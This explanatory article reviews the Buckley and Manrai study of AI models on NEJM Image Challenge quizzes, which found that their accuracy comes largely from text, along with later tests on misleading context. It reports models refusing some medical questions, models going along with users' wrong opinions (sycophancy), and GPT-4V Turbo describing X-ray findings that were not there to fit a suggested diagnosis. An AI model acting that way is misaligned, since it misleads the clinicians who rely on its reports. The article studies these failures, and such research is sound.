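# Do AI models read the image or the text? The Buckley and Manrai study of medical image quizzes

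## The study, the quiz and the change in its conclusion

The Buckley and Manrai study tests how well AI models diagnose illness when they receive a medical image with some text beside it. Thomas Buckley, Arjun Manrai and colleagues at Harvard Medical School posted it in November 2023 as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, and replaced it a year later with a much revised version. Most of its cases come from the Image Challenge, an online quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The main finding in 2023 was that an AI model had outscored the people who take the quiz, but in 2024 it was that the models' accuracy came largely from the text. *Nature Communications* published a journal version in June 2026, but this account follows the two preprints.

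The study tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. (The 2024 version also calls them multimodal foundation models; a "modality" is a kind of input.) In the usual design, one neural network turns the picture into a series of numbers, and a language model processes those numbers together with the words of the question and writes its answer piece by piece. This design doesn't ensure that the model uses the picture. If the words alone make one answer likely, the model can give that answer, and its reply may still read like a description of the image. The 2023 version tested one model, GPT-4V, which was OpenAI's GPT-4 with the ability to accept images and was only weeks old at the time.

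Manrai is an assistant professor of biomedical informatics whose lab applies machine learning and statistics to medical decisions. He is also Senior Deputy Editor of *NEJM AI*, according to Harvard Medical School's page *Arjun Manrai*. Buckley, the first author, is a doctoral student in his lab. The two later built Dr. CaBot, an AI system that explains its reasoning on hard cases. Caruso describes it in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*, a Harvard news article from October 2025. Their co-author Adam Rodman is a practising internist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where he directs AI programs. Harvard Medical School's page *Adam Rodman* lists clinical reasoning among his research subjects. He is an associate editor at *NEJM AI*, according to the Massachusetts Medical Society's *Spring Oration Bios*. Manrai and Rodman therefore both help edit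 a journal from the publisher of the NEJM, whose quiz the study used.

### The quiz and the hospital cases

The NEJM started the Image Challenge in October 2005 and adds a case every week. Each case has an image, a question and five possible answers, one of which is right. The image may be a photograph of a rash, an X-ray or something else a doctor might have to interpret.

The questions range from 4 to 128 words. One case from 2008 shows a chest and asks only "What is the diagnosis?" Most respondents (79%) correctly chose pectus excavatum, a sunken breastbone. A case from 2007 shows skin lesions, and its text adds that they appeared in a recent immigrant from Pakistan and neither itched nor felt numb. The answer was leprosy, but only 25% of respondents chose it, while 29% chose ringworm. The first case can be answered only from the picture, but someone who never saw the second picture could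 still make a decent guess, because the text supplies a travel history and rules some things out. Buckley and colleagues call text informative when it helps to identify the diagnosis in this way, and they use the number of words as a stand-in for how informative it is.

Another study of the same quiz, *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics*, counted more than 85 million responses to 945 cases by December 2023, or about 90,000 per case. On average, 49.4% of the responses were correct. The share ranged from 88% on the easiest case to 16% on the hardest, which is below the 20% expected from random guessing.

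The people who cast those votes are anonymous. Because the quiz is on the website of a journal for doctors, most of them are probably doctors, medical students and other health workers, many answering outside their own specialty. Nobody supervises them, and there is no penalty for a careless answer. The 49% figure is the share of correct votes on each case, averaged over all the cases, rather than any one person's score. A model that scores above 49% has beaten the average vote, which falls far short of beating a dermatologist on rashes or a radiologist on X-rays.

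The study also used 69 clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), a much older format. In a CPC, a patient's doctors present a difficult case in detail. An expert who was not involved in the case then reasons through the possible diagnoses in front of colleagues and chooses the most likely one, before the patient's doctors reveal the confirmed diagnosis. The NEJM has published these cases continuously since 1923, and Manrai told Caruso that they are known for distractions and red herrings. Researchers have used them to test computers since 1959, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*.

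Unlike a quiz case, a CPC has a long text that carries most of the evidence. The images supplement the text, and there are no answer options. Physicians therefore checked whether the model's differential diagnosis, its list of conditions that could explain the case, included the right one.

### Shortcuts and valid tests

A right answer in the quiz can come from the image, from the text or from both, and the total score is the same in each case. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the general problem, and both versions of the Harvard study cite them for it. A shortcut, in their definition, is a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a way of scoring them.)

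One of their examples is a program trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The program had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token that appeared on that hospital's images. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the program could make a reasonable guess about a patient from the hospital alone, having learned very little about pneumonia.

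The pneumonia program's score was genuine, and it was good evidence that the program could sort scans from familiar hospitals, but poor evidence that it could recognise the disease. Whether a score supports a particular claim is a question of benchmark validity. The idea comes from psychological testing, where it is called construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question. Validity therefore depends on both the score and the claim it is used to support.

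In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the preceding five years and found that 60% relied on public benchmarks built from medical exams. They argue that these exams are a rough sign of a person's readiness to practise because examiners have refined them over decades of watching how people perform, but that there is no compelling reason to assume they serve the same purpose for a language model. The Image Challenge is not a licensing exam, but the argument still applies because a person and a model can reach the same score in different ways.

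Using text that the quiz itself provides may not be a shortcut. Doctors look at scans with the patient's history in mind, and the NEJM prints the text for people to use. Geirhos and colleagues accept that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". An answer drawn from the text is as good as any other for showing that a model can solve illustrated quiz cases, but it is very weak evidence that the model can interpret medical images.

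Researchers have to change the test to find out whether a model relies on the image or the text. Geirhos and colleagues point out that an intended rule and a shortcut give the same results as long as the test items resemble the training items, and give different results only on items that differ systematically from them. In both versions of their study, Buckley and colleagues gave the model the image alone or the text alone. In the second version, they also added text that pointed to a wrong diagnosis.

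### The 2023 version

*Accuracy of a Vision-Language Model on Challenging Medical Cases*, the first preprint by Buckley and colleagues, reported first that GPT-4V, a general-purpose model, answered 61% of 934 Image Challenge cases correctly, compared with 49% for the human respondents. The model did better at every level of difficulty, for every skin tone, and for every type of image except radiographic ones such as X-rays, where it and the respondents did equally well.

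The paper had already reported the effect of text, further down. GPT-4V did better on cases with longer and more informative text, while the respondents did about as well with little text as with a lot. On the CPCs, the model did worse with text and images than with text alone. Buckley and colleagues named shortcut reasoning as a risk and ended their abstract by cautioning that the accuracy of such models may depend heavily on context.

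The team was not naive about its result in the 2023 version. It had not shown that an AI model reads medical images better than doctors do, because the humans were anonymous quiz-takers and the 61% was a score for image and text combined. But a reader who saw only the headline comparison could easily conclude that it had.

### The 2024 version

The November 2024 revision has a different title, *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*. It covers 945 quiz cases and the 69 CPCs, and it compares four models on the quiz. Two were GPT-4V Turbo, a later release of OpenAI's model, and Google's Gemini Pro 1.0. The other two were open models: Llama-3.2-90B from Meta, and LLaVA-Med-v1.5, which Microsoft researchers had adapted to biomedicine. All four date from 2023 or 2024 and are several generations behind current systems.

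The table gives the percentage of quiz cases that each answered correctly when given both the image and the text. The difficulty levels divide the cases into roughly equal thirds by how well the human respondents did.

| | All 945 cases | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 49 | 65 | 49 | 35 |
| GPT-4V Turbo | 63 | 77 | 69 | 42 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 58 | 74 | 61 | 40 |
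| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 41 | 56 | 44 | 24 |
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5 | 31 | 41 | 31 | 22 |

GPT-4V Turbo and Llama, at least, still outscored the respondents. The other two models fell well short of the human average, and on the hard cases they were not far above guessing. Low scores can reflect refusals as well as inability, because Buckley and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a wrong answer. Models of this period did refuse medical questions. In *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics*, a preview version of GPT-4 with vision responded to only 76% of the cases.

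The 2024 abstract omits the model's win over the respondents, which appears in the paper's first table. The abstract first reports that, across all the models, image predictions relied mostly on text, and that accuracy rose steadily as the informative text grew longer. It then describes the new experiment, in which even a mild suggestion of a wrong diagnosis sharply reduced accuracy on cases that GPT-4V Turbo had solved from the image alone. The closing caution about context has become a finding that accuracy is "largely driven, for better and worse, by their exploitation of text".

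Buckley and colleagues reached the new conclusion without retracting anything. It changed partly because the claim under test changed. The first paper's title refers to accuracy on medical *cases*, and the second's refers to predictions from medical *images*. A score of 61% with text included is reasonable evidence of accuracy on cases but weak evidence about predictions from images. The rest of the change comes from new data. With only one model tested, the text effect might have been a quirk of GPT-4V, but finding it in models from four developers makes that much less likely. Adding misleading text also directly tested what happens when the words and the picture disagree.

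The results for Gemini, Llama and LLaVA-Med, and everything about misleading text, date from 2024. Both versions of the paper share one entry on the preprint server, which shows the newest version by default. A reader who follows a 2023 citation about GPT-4V outperforming the quiz-takers will therefore find a paper with a different title and main conclusion.

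## Removing the image or the text

For the 2024 version, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-4V Turbo each of the 945 quiz cases in three forms: the image alone, the text alone, and both together. Every form included the five answer options. The cases are the same in all three forms, so a large difference in the overall score has to come from what they removed.

| | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
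|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V Turbo, image and text | 63% | 60–66% |
| GPT-4V Turbo, text only | 48% | 44–51% |
| GPT-4V Turbo, image only | 37% | 34–40% |
| Human respondents, image and text | 49% | 49–50% |
| Random guessing | 20% | |

Given only the text, the model did about as well on the image quiz as the average vote of people who had both the image and the text.

Adding the text to the image raised the score by 26 points (from 37% to 63%), and adding the image to the text raised it by 15 (from 48% to 63%). The text therefore helped the model more, but the image still added a net gain of about 140 right answers on 945 cases. These gains don't measure each source's share of the credit, because some cases can be solved from either source, and removing one doesn't lower the score on those cases.

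Some of the right answers were also lucky guesses. As a rough approximation, suppose the model either identifies the right answer or picks one of the five options at random. If it identifies a share *k* of the answers, it should score *k* + (1 − *k*)/5. A score of 37% with the image alone then means that it identified about 21% of the answers without guessing, and a score of 63% with both the image and the text means about 54%.

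Refusals complicate the comparison. When the text was only "What is the diagnosis?" and there was no picture, GPT-4V Turbo often declined to answer. This was sensible but counted as an error, whereas a guess would have been right one time in five. (In the 2023 version, refusals pushed the text-only score below chance on such questions.) The text-only score of 48% is therefore lower than it would have been if the model had always picked an option. If the model had refused 20% of the text-only cases, guessing on them would have added 4 points, and the image's contribution would have been 11 points instead of 15. Refusals to interpret a medical picture could lower the image-only score in the same way.

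A later model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7, also gained a lot from text. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues found that adding the text raised its accuracy from 47% to 89% on 272 cases, all of which had some clinical text.

### Short and long questions

Buckley and colleagues also divided the cases into ten roughly equal groups (deciles) by the number of words in the question.

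On the shortest questions, GPT-4V Turbo did no better with image and text than with the image alone, as expected when the text contains almost no information. These questions are the closest the quiz comes to a pure test of reading images, and the model scored well above chance on them but below the human respondents.

In the middle of the range, the model did better with both the image and the text than with either alone, and from about the third decile upwards it also outscored the respondents. This is the study's best evidence that the model can combine the two sources.

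On the longest questions, adding the image to the text made no measurable difference to the model's scores, which were far lower with the image alone. The model may have ignored the image, or the text may have been enough to make the diagnosis, as a sufficiently full description might be for a doctor. These scores can't separate the two explanations, because in an ordinary quiz case the image and the text point to the same answer.

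All four models were more accurate on longer questions. With each decile increase in question length, accuracy rose by 8.9% for Gemini, 9.6% for Llama, 10.2% for GPT-4V Turbo and 11.8% for LLaVA-Med. These are relative gains, so a 10% gain takes a model from 50% to 55%. If the gains compound over the nine steps, each model was between 2.2 and 2.7 times as accurate on the longest questions as on the shortest. LLaVA-Med had the largest relative gain but started from the lowest accuracy. At its average score of 31%, one step adds less than 4 percentage points, compared with more than 6 for GPT-4V Turbo.

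This trend is weaker evidence than the removal of the text. Researchers who delete the text from a case know what they have changed, but question length was not assigned at random, so cases with long questions may differ in other ways. The results section reports the three-way comparison only for GPT-4V Turbo, so the trend is the main evidence for the other models.

Publication date is one such difference, because recent quiz cases have more text than old ones. Suh, Shim and colleagues (2024) had the same problem in *Comparing Large Language Model and Human Reader Accuracy*, which used 272 radiology cases from the quiz. The odds of a correct answer were 3.2 to 6.6 times as high with long text as with short text, depending on the model. But the "short" cases were from 2005 to 2015 and the "long" cases from 2016 to 2024, so the result may also reflect other changes in the quiz over those years.

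Refusals could also produce part of the trend, though they probably aren't the main cause. In *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics*, the preview version of GPT-4 with vision was more likely to answer longer questions. If refusals count as errors, its accuracy would rise with question length even if its diagnoses got no better. But Gemini 1.0 answered all but one of the 945 cases in that study, and Buckley and colleagues still found a gain of 8.9% per decile for Gemini.

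Two results suggest that the cases with long questions are not simply easier. Respondents scored about the same at every question length, and on the longest questions GPT-4V Turbo did much worse with the image alone than when it also had the text. The conclusion that text drives much of that model's accuracy therefore looks well supported, though the exact size of the gain per decile is much less certain.

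### What the answers looked like

The 2023 version printed GPT-4V's answers to a few cases in full. In the leprosy case, the model answered scrofula, a tuberculous infection of the lymph nodes in the neck, when given only the image. From the text alone, it correctly chose leprosy, reasoning that the disease is more common in parts of Pakistan and that the skin doesn't always go numb early on. With both sources it again chose leprosy, "based on the image provided and the information given". Since the image alone had led it to a different disease, the text probably determined this answer, even though the reply cited both.

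Another question asked for the diagnosis of a patient's rash and mentioned that it had been examined under ultraviolet light. The answer was erythrasma, a bacterial skin infection that glows coral red under that light. Only 28% of respondents chose it, while GPT-4V got it right in all three conditions. Given only the text, GPT-4V chose erythrasma as the option that ultraviolet light could specifically identify, and mentioned the coral-red glow. Given both the text and the image, it wrote that the image showed a rash glowing coral red. It may have got this from the image, since it also answered correctly from the image alone. But because it had mentioned the glow without the image too, its correct description doesn't prove that it used the image.

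The sunken chest case had the opposite result. Given only the image, GPT-4V diagnosed pectus carinatum, in which the breastbone sticks out instead of in. Given only the text ("What is the diagnosis?"), it couldn't answer and asked for a description of the case. Given both, it repeated pectus carinatum, and the text contained no information that could correct the mistake. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it described a "prominence or protrusion" of the chest wall and then reasoned correctly from this false observation.

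Buckley and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs. GPT-4V's answers to a single case are also unstable. In a case with an abdominal X-ray, it gave the wrong answer from the image alone and the right one when it also had the question, although the question didn't describe what the X-ray showed. In further trials, the model often switched between two of the options. A change of answer in one case may be noise, so the comparison is informative only over hundreds of cases.

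### What the human scores can show

The 2024 abstract contrasts the models with people, whose performance "did not improve with informative text". But the respondents always had both the image and the text, so the data don't support the conclusion that people relied on the image while the models relied on the text.

People's accuracy may also have stayed flat because the journal's editors write more when a picture is ambiguous. The extra text would then help people with the cases they would otherwise find hardest, so their average could stay near 49% at every length even if they relied heavily on the text. Buckley and colleagues note that radiologists and pathologists use written information to improve their diagnoses.

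Suh and colleagues tested eleven identified readers, including seven junior faculty radiologists, and found that text length made no difference to their accuracy either. This makes it less likely that careless anonymous voting produced the flat line. But they too compared different cases and did not remove the text, so the other explanation is still possible. A better experiment would give some doctors the image alone and others the image with its text.

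The level of the human score is a separate problem. In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), nine physicians answered 207 recent quiz cases, each taking those in their own specialty. They got 77.8% right from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. GPT-4V scored 81.6%, not significantly different from the physicians' score from memory. On the radiology cases of Suh and colleagues, the junior faculty radiologists scored 80.9%, against 59.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model tested.

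Only 49% of the anonymous votes were correct, but in *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics*, the most popular answer was right in 90.8% of cases. Wrong votes were spread over four options, so the right answer could win with much less than half of the votes. GPT-4V Turbo's score of 48% from text alone is about the same as the accuracy of a typical vote, but far below that of the most popular answer or a specialist.

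### Leaked answers and recent cases

The quiz is public, so its questions and answers may be in a model's training data. Such data leakage would inflate the scores. It could also be mistaken for an effect of the text, because a long, distinctive case history is easier to match to a memorised answer than "What is the diagnosis?", which appears in many cases.

GPT-4V Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, so Buckley and colleagues compared its accuracy before and after that date. It answered 89% of 35 cases from after April 2023 correctly, and 79% of the earlier cases from 2018 onwards (278 of them in the paper's table, 273 in its running text). They also searched the web for the newer images and questions and found no sign that they had been online before the quiz used them. They concluded that leakage was unlikely to have inflated the model's accuracy.

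The comparison is reassuring but can't exclude leakage. Newer cases have more text, which should make them easier for the model and could have hidden a gain of several points from memorised answers on the earlier cases. The sample of 35 cases is also very small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 89% score is wide, from 73% to 97%. Buckley and colleagues recognised the problem with publication date and ran supplementary analyses to address it.

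The published figures imply that GPT-4V Turbo scored only about 54% on the cases from before 2018. Those cases had been online the longest, so the model should have done best on them if its accuracy came mainly from memorised answers. Its high score on the newest cases also shows that it can do well on text-rich questions it almost certainly hadn't seen. Leakage may have raised the scores somewhat, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern well.

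The difference between old and new cases helps explain why studies of the same quiz reported different scores. Han, Adams and colleagues reported in *Comparative Analysis of GPT-4Vision, GPT-4 and Open Source LLMs* that GPT-4V correctly answered 88.7% of 348 quiz cases, all from 2017 onwards, compared with 63% in the Harvard study. Buckley and colleagues attribute the higher score to recent cases having more text.

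The results of Han and colleagues fit this explanation well. They also gave the cases without the images to GPT-4, which scored 77.8%. The text of these cases was evidently very informative, since GPT-4V Turbo scored only 48% from text alone across the whole quiz.

The choice of cases probably doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-4V Turbo scored about 80% on all the Harvard study's cases from 2018 onwards, and GPT-4V scored 81.6% on the recent cases that Jin and colleagues used. Restricting the test to recent cases therefore accounts for about 17 of the 26 points between 63% and 88.7%. Differences in prompts, model versions or the handling of refusals might explain the rest.

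### Adding images to long hospital cases

The 69 clinicopathological conferences test what images add when the text is already long and detailed. In the 2023 version, GPT-4V listed the right diagnosis in 80% of cases when given only the text. Adding the images lowered this to 58%, or about 15 fewer cases. The share of cases in which it ranked the right diagnosis first barely changed, from 32% to 30%.

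The images thus affected the model's first choice only a little, but the rest of its list much more. That matters in practice because a doctor might use such a list to check for a diagnosis they had overlooked. But a longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, so this measure depends partly on the list's length.

For the 2024 version, the team tested GPT-4V and GPT-4V Turbo, and found that adding images either lowered performance or made no difference. They also gave GPT-4V Turbo various combinations of the text, images, captions and tables of test results, and the quality of its lists, scored from 0 to 5, stayed about the same. The large drop in the first version may therefore have been partly due to a weakness of one early model, although the newer model didn't benefit from the images either. *Multimodal Performance of GPT-4 in Complex Ophthalmology Cases* similarly reports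 that GPT-4 found the right diagnosis in 47.9% of cases from text alone and in 38.4% with images.

Buckley and colleagues suggested that the images diluted the useful information in the text. If so, the written case gave the model most of what it needed, and the images made it harder to pick out what mattered. The model may also have misread some of the scans and treated its mistakes as evidence, as it did with the sunken chest. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

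One physician, Rodman, graded all the answers. It is often obvious whether a list contains the confirmed diagnosis, but some cases require judgement, such as when the model names a closely related disease. Graders could disagree even more about the quality of a whole list. When Jin and colleagues had second physicians assess some of GPT-4V's quiz answers, agreement about its descriptions of the images was only moderate (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A second grader would have shown how much the hospital-case results depended on Rodman's judgement. Grading differences alone probably can't explain a drop of 22 points, but they could easily explain small differences in the quality scores.

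## Adding text that points to the wrong diagnosis

For the 2024 version, Buckley and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4V Turbo would follow the image or the text when the two conflicted. They took the 348 cases that the model had answered correctly from the image alone and added text that pointed to a wrong option. They did this for all four wrong options in each case, which made 1,392 trials for each type of misleading text.

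One type of added text was a sentence saying that an "esteemed colleague" had taken the patient's history and thought the symptoms "closely align" with the wrong disease. The other was an invented patient vignette, a short case description. GPT-4 wrote the vignettes and was told to make each one strongly suggest the wrong disease.

With the colleague's suggestion, GPT-4V Turbo answered correctly in 27% of trials, chose the suggested disease in 68%, and chose another wrong option in 5.2%. With the vignettes, its accuracy was 6.8%, and its most common answer was again the suggested disease. The patient descriptions misled the model even more often than the colleague's suggestion did, so deference to a colleague can't fully explain its errors.

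The text that had this effect was stronger than the "mild suggestions" described in the paper's abstract. The colleague claims to have information that the model can't check, and the vignettes were meant to be persuasive. In the prompts printed in the paper, the colleague's sentence also replaces the quiz's own question, so the model had no accurate text to compare it with. A single wrong remark in an otherwise accurate record might mislead the model less.

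### Two contrasting cases

One case shows the chest X-ray of a 23-year-old man after a motor vehicle accident. The correct diagnosis is pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked into the space around the lung. GPT-4V Turbo had identified it from the X-ray alone, but it followed all four wrong suggestions when they were added as text.

When the colleague suggested aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, the model described a widening of the central chest as a classic sign of it. When the colleague suggested a ruptured diaphragm, it described disruption around the left side of the diaphragm, and for vertebral fractures, irregular vertebrae. These two answers contradict the first, in which the model had reported no obvious signs of either injury. For the fourth suggestion, a ruptured heart, the model wrote that the X-ray showed no classic signs but chose the diagnosis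 anyway because of the reported history.

The other case is a photograph of Becker's nevus, a dark and unusually hairy patch of skin. The model rejected all four suggestions. For example, it ruled out hypomelanosis of Ito because that condition makes patches of skin paler and doesn't usually cause extra hair growth.

Human respondents found the X-ray and the nevus about equally hard (55% and 51% answered correctly), so difficulty for people doesn't explain the contrast. The wrong options may explain it better. A car crash can cause all five conditions listed for the X-ray, while the colour and hair of the nevus clearly conflict with some of its wrong options. This is only a guess from two cases.

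### How much of the fall was due to the text

The fall from 100% to 27% overstates the effect of the misleading text. Accuracy started at 100% because the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly, and some of those answers were lucky. The model's answers also vary between runs, so it would have missed some of the 348 cases on a second attempt even without the misleading text.

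One estimate of this instability comes from the 5.2% of trials that ended in some other wrong answer. If random errors fell evenly on the four wrong options, three quarters of them would land on options that the colleague hadn't suggested. The random error rate would then be about 7% (5.2% divided by three quarters), which would explain little of a 73-point fall.

This estimate is probably too low, because an unsure model may take the suggestion instead of guessing. The rough guessing calculation for the image-only scores is more pessimistic, and implies that the model identified about 200 of the 348 answers and guessed the other 150 or so. On a second attempt it would guess a fifth of those correctly, for an overall accuracy of about 66%. The text would then have lowered accuracy by 39 points instead of 73.

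But neither estimate explains how often the model chose the suggested disease. Random error alone would lead it to choose that disease in about 2% of answers by the first estimate and about 9% by the second, but it did so in 68%. The paper's confidence interval, 66% to 71%, is somewhat too narrow because it treats four trials with the same image as independent. Even an interval twice as wide would be far above 9%, so the model was clearly following the text.

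### Was it wrong to follow the text?

A reported history is evidence, and the model had no way to detect that this one was false. Suppose an X-ray makes the right disease seven times as likely as the suggested one, but a colleague is ten times as likely to report these symptoms if the patient has the suggested disease. The odds are 10 to 7 in favour of the suggested disease, and a sensible doctor would lean towards it. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4V Turbo had good reason to give the image less weight, since it had answered only 37% of all the quiz cases correctly from the image alone.

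Doctors do benefit from written information. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed 16 studies in which the same readers interpreted tests both ways. The quiz data do not include this comparison. Accuracy in the reviewed studies improved overall with clinical information, and no study found a significant reduction. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* describes a later review of 22 studies, of which 15 found an improvement, six no significant change and one a decline. Buckley and colleagues cite both reviews.

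People can also miss visible features in a picture until they are put into words. *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance* reports that experts and medical students gained about 20% in diagnostic accuracy when given a verbal description of features that were clearly visible in the photographs.

Those results mostly concern helpful information. No human group took the Harvard team's misleading-text test, but similar experiments suggest that people would have done badly too. In *Seeing isn't necessarily believing* (Fawver, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), 21 radiologists reviewed 16 bone and joint cases, some with a history that pointed away from the right diagnosis. The mismatched histories lowered accuracy by about 40%. Eye tracking showed that most errors came after the radiologist had looked directly at the abnormality for more than a second.

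In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested something closer to the colleague's suggestion. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The tasks are too different to rank the radiologists against GPT-4V Turbo, but people are clearly susceptible to wrong suggestions too.

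A better criticism of GPT-4V Turbo is that, according to Buckley and colleagues, it often reinterpreted the image to fit the text and rarely recognised the discrepancy. A doctor who trusts the history more than the X-ray can still report that the X-ray seems to show something else. The answers they print are examples and don't establish how often the model did this. In the accident case, the danger is that a user would take the model's description of a widened chest as independent support for the colleague's diagnosis, when that diagnosis had probably produced the description.

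Accompanying text can also influence radiologists. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, paired ambiguous chest films of children with invented histories that suggested either a healthy child or bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways. The histories changed both the radiologists' diagnoses and the features they reported seeing. Norman and colleagues argue that some of this influence is appropriate, since a heart can look enlarged simply because the patient was turned to one side. But they had chosen films that were hard to read, while GPT-4V Turbo changed its account of images it had already interpreted correctly.

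### Tests of newer models

Later models have the same weakness. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked eight models whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays was abnormal. Half were normal, so guessing would score 50%. When they replaced each patient's text with text from a patient in the other group, accuracy fell from 83% to 18% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 83% to 17% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. All eight models scored between 17% and 34% after the swap. Swapping the X-ray instead made little difference to most of them.

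The two frontier models scored about what they would have if they had ignored the X-ray. Given only the text, each was right 83% of the time. With text from the opposite group, a model that read only the text should therefore be wrong about 83% of the time and right about 17% of the time.

Following the text over the X-ray may have been reasonable. From the X-ray alone, GPT-5 scored 67% and Gemini 3 Pro 68%. A model that is right 83% of the time from text and 67% from X-rays should usually follow the text when the two conflict. The paper also calls the text a clinical history in some places and a radiology report in others. If it was a report, the models were relying on what looked like a radiologist's reading of the same X-ray, which is more defensible than relying on a history. Their errors may come as much from reading images poorly as from relying too much on the text.

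Irrelevant text was a much smaller problem for the frontier models. Restrepo and colleagues added as many as five earlier reports, most of them on other parts of the body, such as the brain or a knee. With all five, accuracy fell only from 86% to 84% for GPT-5, but from 79% to 66% for LLaVA 1.5, a small open model.

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) came closest to repeating the Harvard experiment. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 240 chest X-rays with 12 possible answers. For each model, it measured changes only on the cases the model had got right from the image alone. A radiologist prepared extra text and images that implied a particular wrong finding. The team also added accurate material to the same cases, providing a baseline that the Harvard experiment lacks. The table gives averages across the ten models.

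| Added material | Correct answers lost with accurate version | Correct answers lost with misleading version | Share of misleading-version losses that matched the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the examination | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Report on an earlier X-ray | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note on the current X-ray | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
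| Arrow on the current X-ray | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The models abandoned many correct answers even when the added material was accurate, and this instability is a serious problem for this kind of test. It could explain much of the loss in the first row, but not the result for the preliminary notes, where the models abandoned nearly six times as many correct answers with the misleading version as with the accurate one. Misleading images also changed answers but seldom led the models to the suggested finding. Lee and colleagues caution that the images may have conveyed that finding less clearly than the text did.

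All ten models did poorly from the image alone, scoring between 8.3% and 35.8%, when guessing would score 8.3%. Some of their initial right answers were therefore probably luck, and the weakest model had only 20 right answers that the added text could turn wrong. Lee and colleagues also asked for a single letter and set the commercial models to minimal reasoning effort, so these models might do better with more time to reason.

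Instructions can help, but the wording seems to matter. In a small follow-up test, Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to prefer the image whenever the context disagreed with it. This reduced its losses due to misleading preliminary notes from 76.7% to 41.1%. Telling it only that the image was the primary evidence had no clear effect. Restrepo and colleagues also found no meaningful improvement when they told their models to prioritise the image.

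The misleading text can also be the user's own opinion, and a model's tendency to go along with the user is called sycophancy. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 2,122 medical images, adding a wrong opinion from a supposed patient, student or physician. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the user's wrong answer 46% of the time, GPT-4.1 59%, and LLaVA-Med-v1.5, the weakest model in the Harvard comparison, 99%. These rates are probably somewhat inflated, because the team kept prompts that had worked in preliminary trials and counted cases in which a model would have chosen the same wrong answer without the user's opinion.

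A model that detects the conflict may still abandon its correct answer. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, had a scripted user dispute correct answers to yes/no questions about scans, sometimes with a fabricated prescription as evidence. Four small open models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers in the main version of the test. Adding the prescription raised this rate from 45.9% to 89.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with one script, but lowered it from 77.7% to 50.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B with another.

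In 915 conversations, a model explicitly rejected the prescription as evidence and kept the right answer, but in 40% of these it later switched to the wrong one. In another version of the test, Qwen3-VL-8B dismissed the prescription as a placeholder and wrote that the scan clearly showed both kidneys, but in the same reply it gave the prescription's answer, that the scan did not show both.

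## What the study and later tests say about medical benchmarks

The main lesson of the 2024 version for medical benchmarks is that a high score on an image quiz doesn't show that a model can read medical images. The team also called for trials that measure how such models change clinicians' behaviour. A better quiz could show whether a model interprets a picture, but a hospital also needs to know how doctors respond to the model's answers. A doctor may correct the model's mistake or make a new one, and a quiz that the model takes alone can't measure either.

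Rodman, a member of the team, made a broader criticism as lead author of a March 2025 article in *NEJM AI*, *When It Comes to Benchmarks, Humans Are the Only Way*. According to Hi-network's *With AI models clobbering every benchmark, it's time for human evaluation* (2025), the article argues that models now do so well on the usual medical tests that the scores are no longer useful. Rodman and his co-authors want to borrow methods from medical training, such as role-playing with people, but concede that studies of people using AI are far slower than benchmark tests.

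Manrai (2025) argued in a December lecture at Lowell General Hospital, *Generative AI and Medical Diagnosis*, that the accuracy of a final diagnosis doesn't measure many of the skills involved in clinical reasoning. Manrai wrote on a closing slide that "both AI and our evaluations of AI are limited", and asked whether there was clinical-grade evidence that AI works. The article and the lecture are about medical AI in general, so neither adds evidence about how models use pictures. That evidence comes mostly from other research groups.

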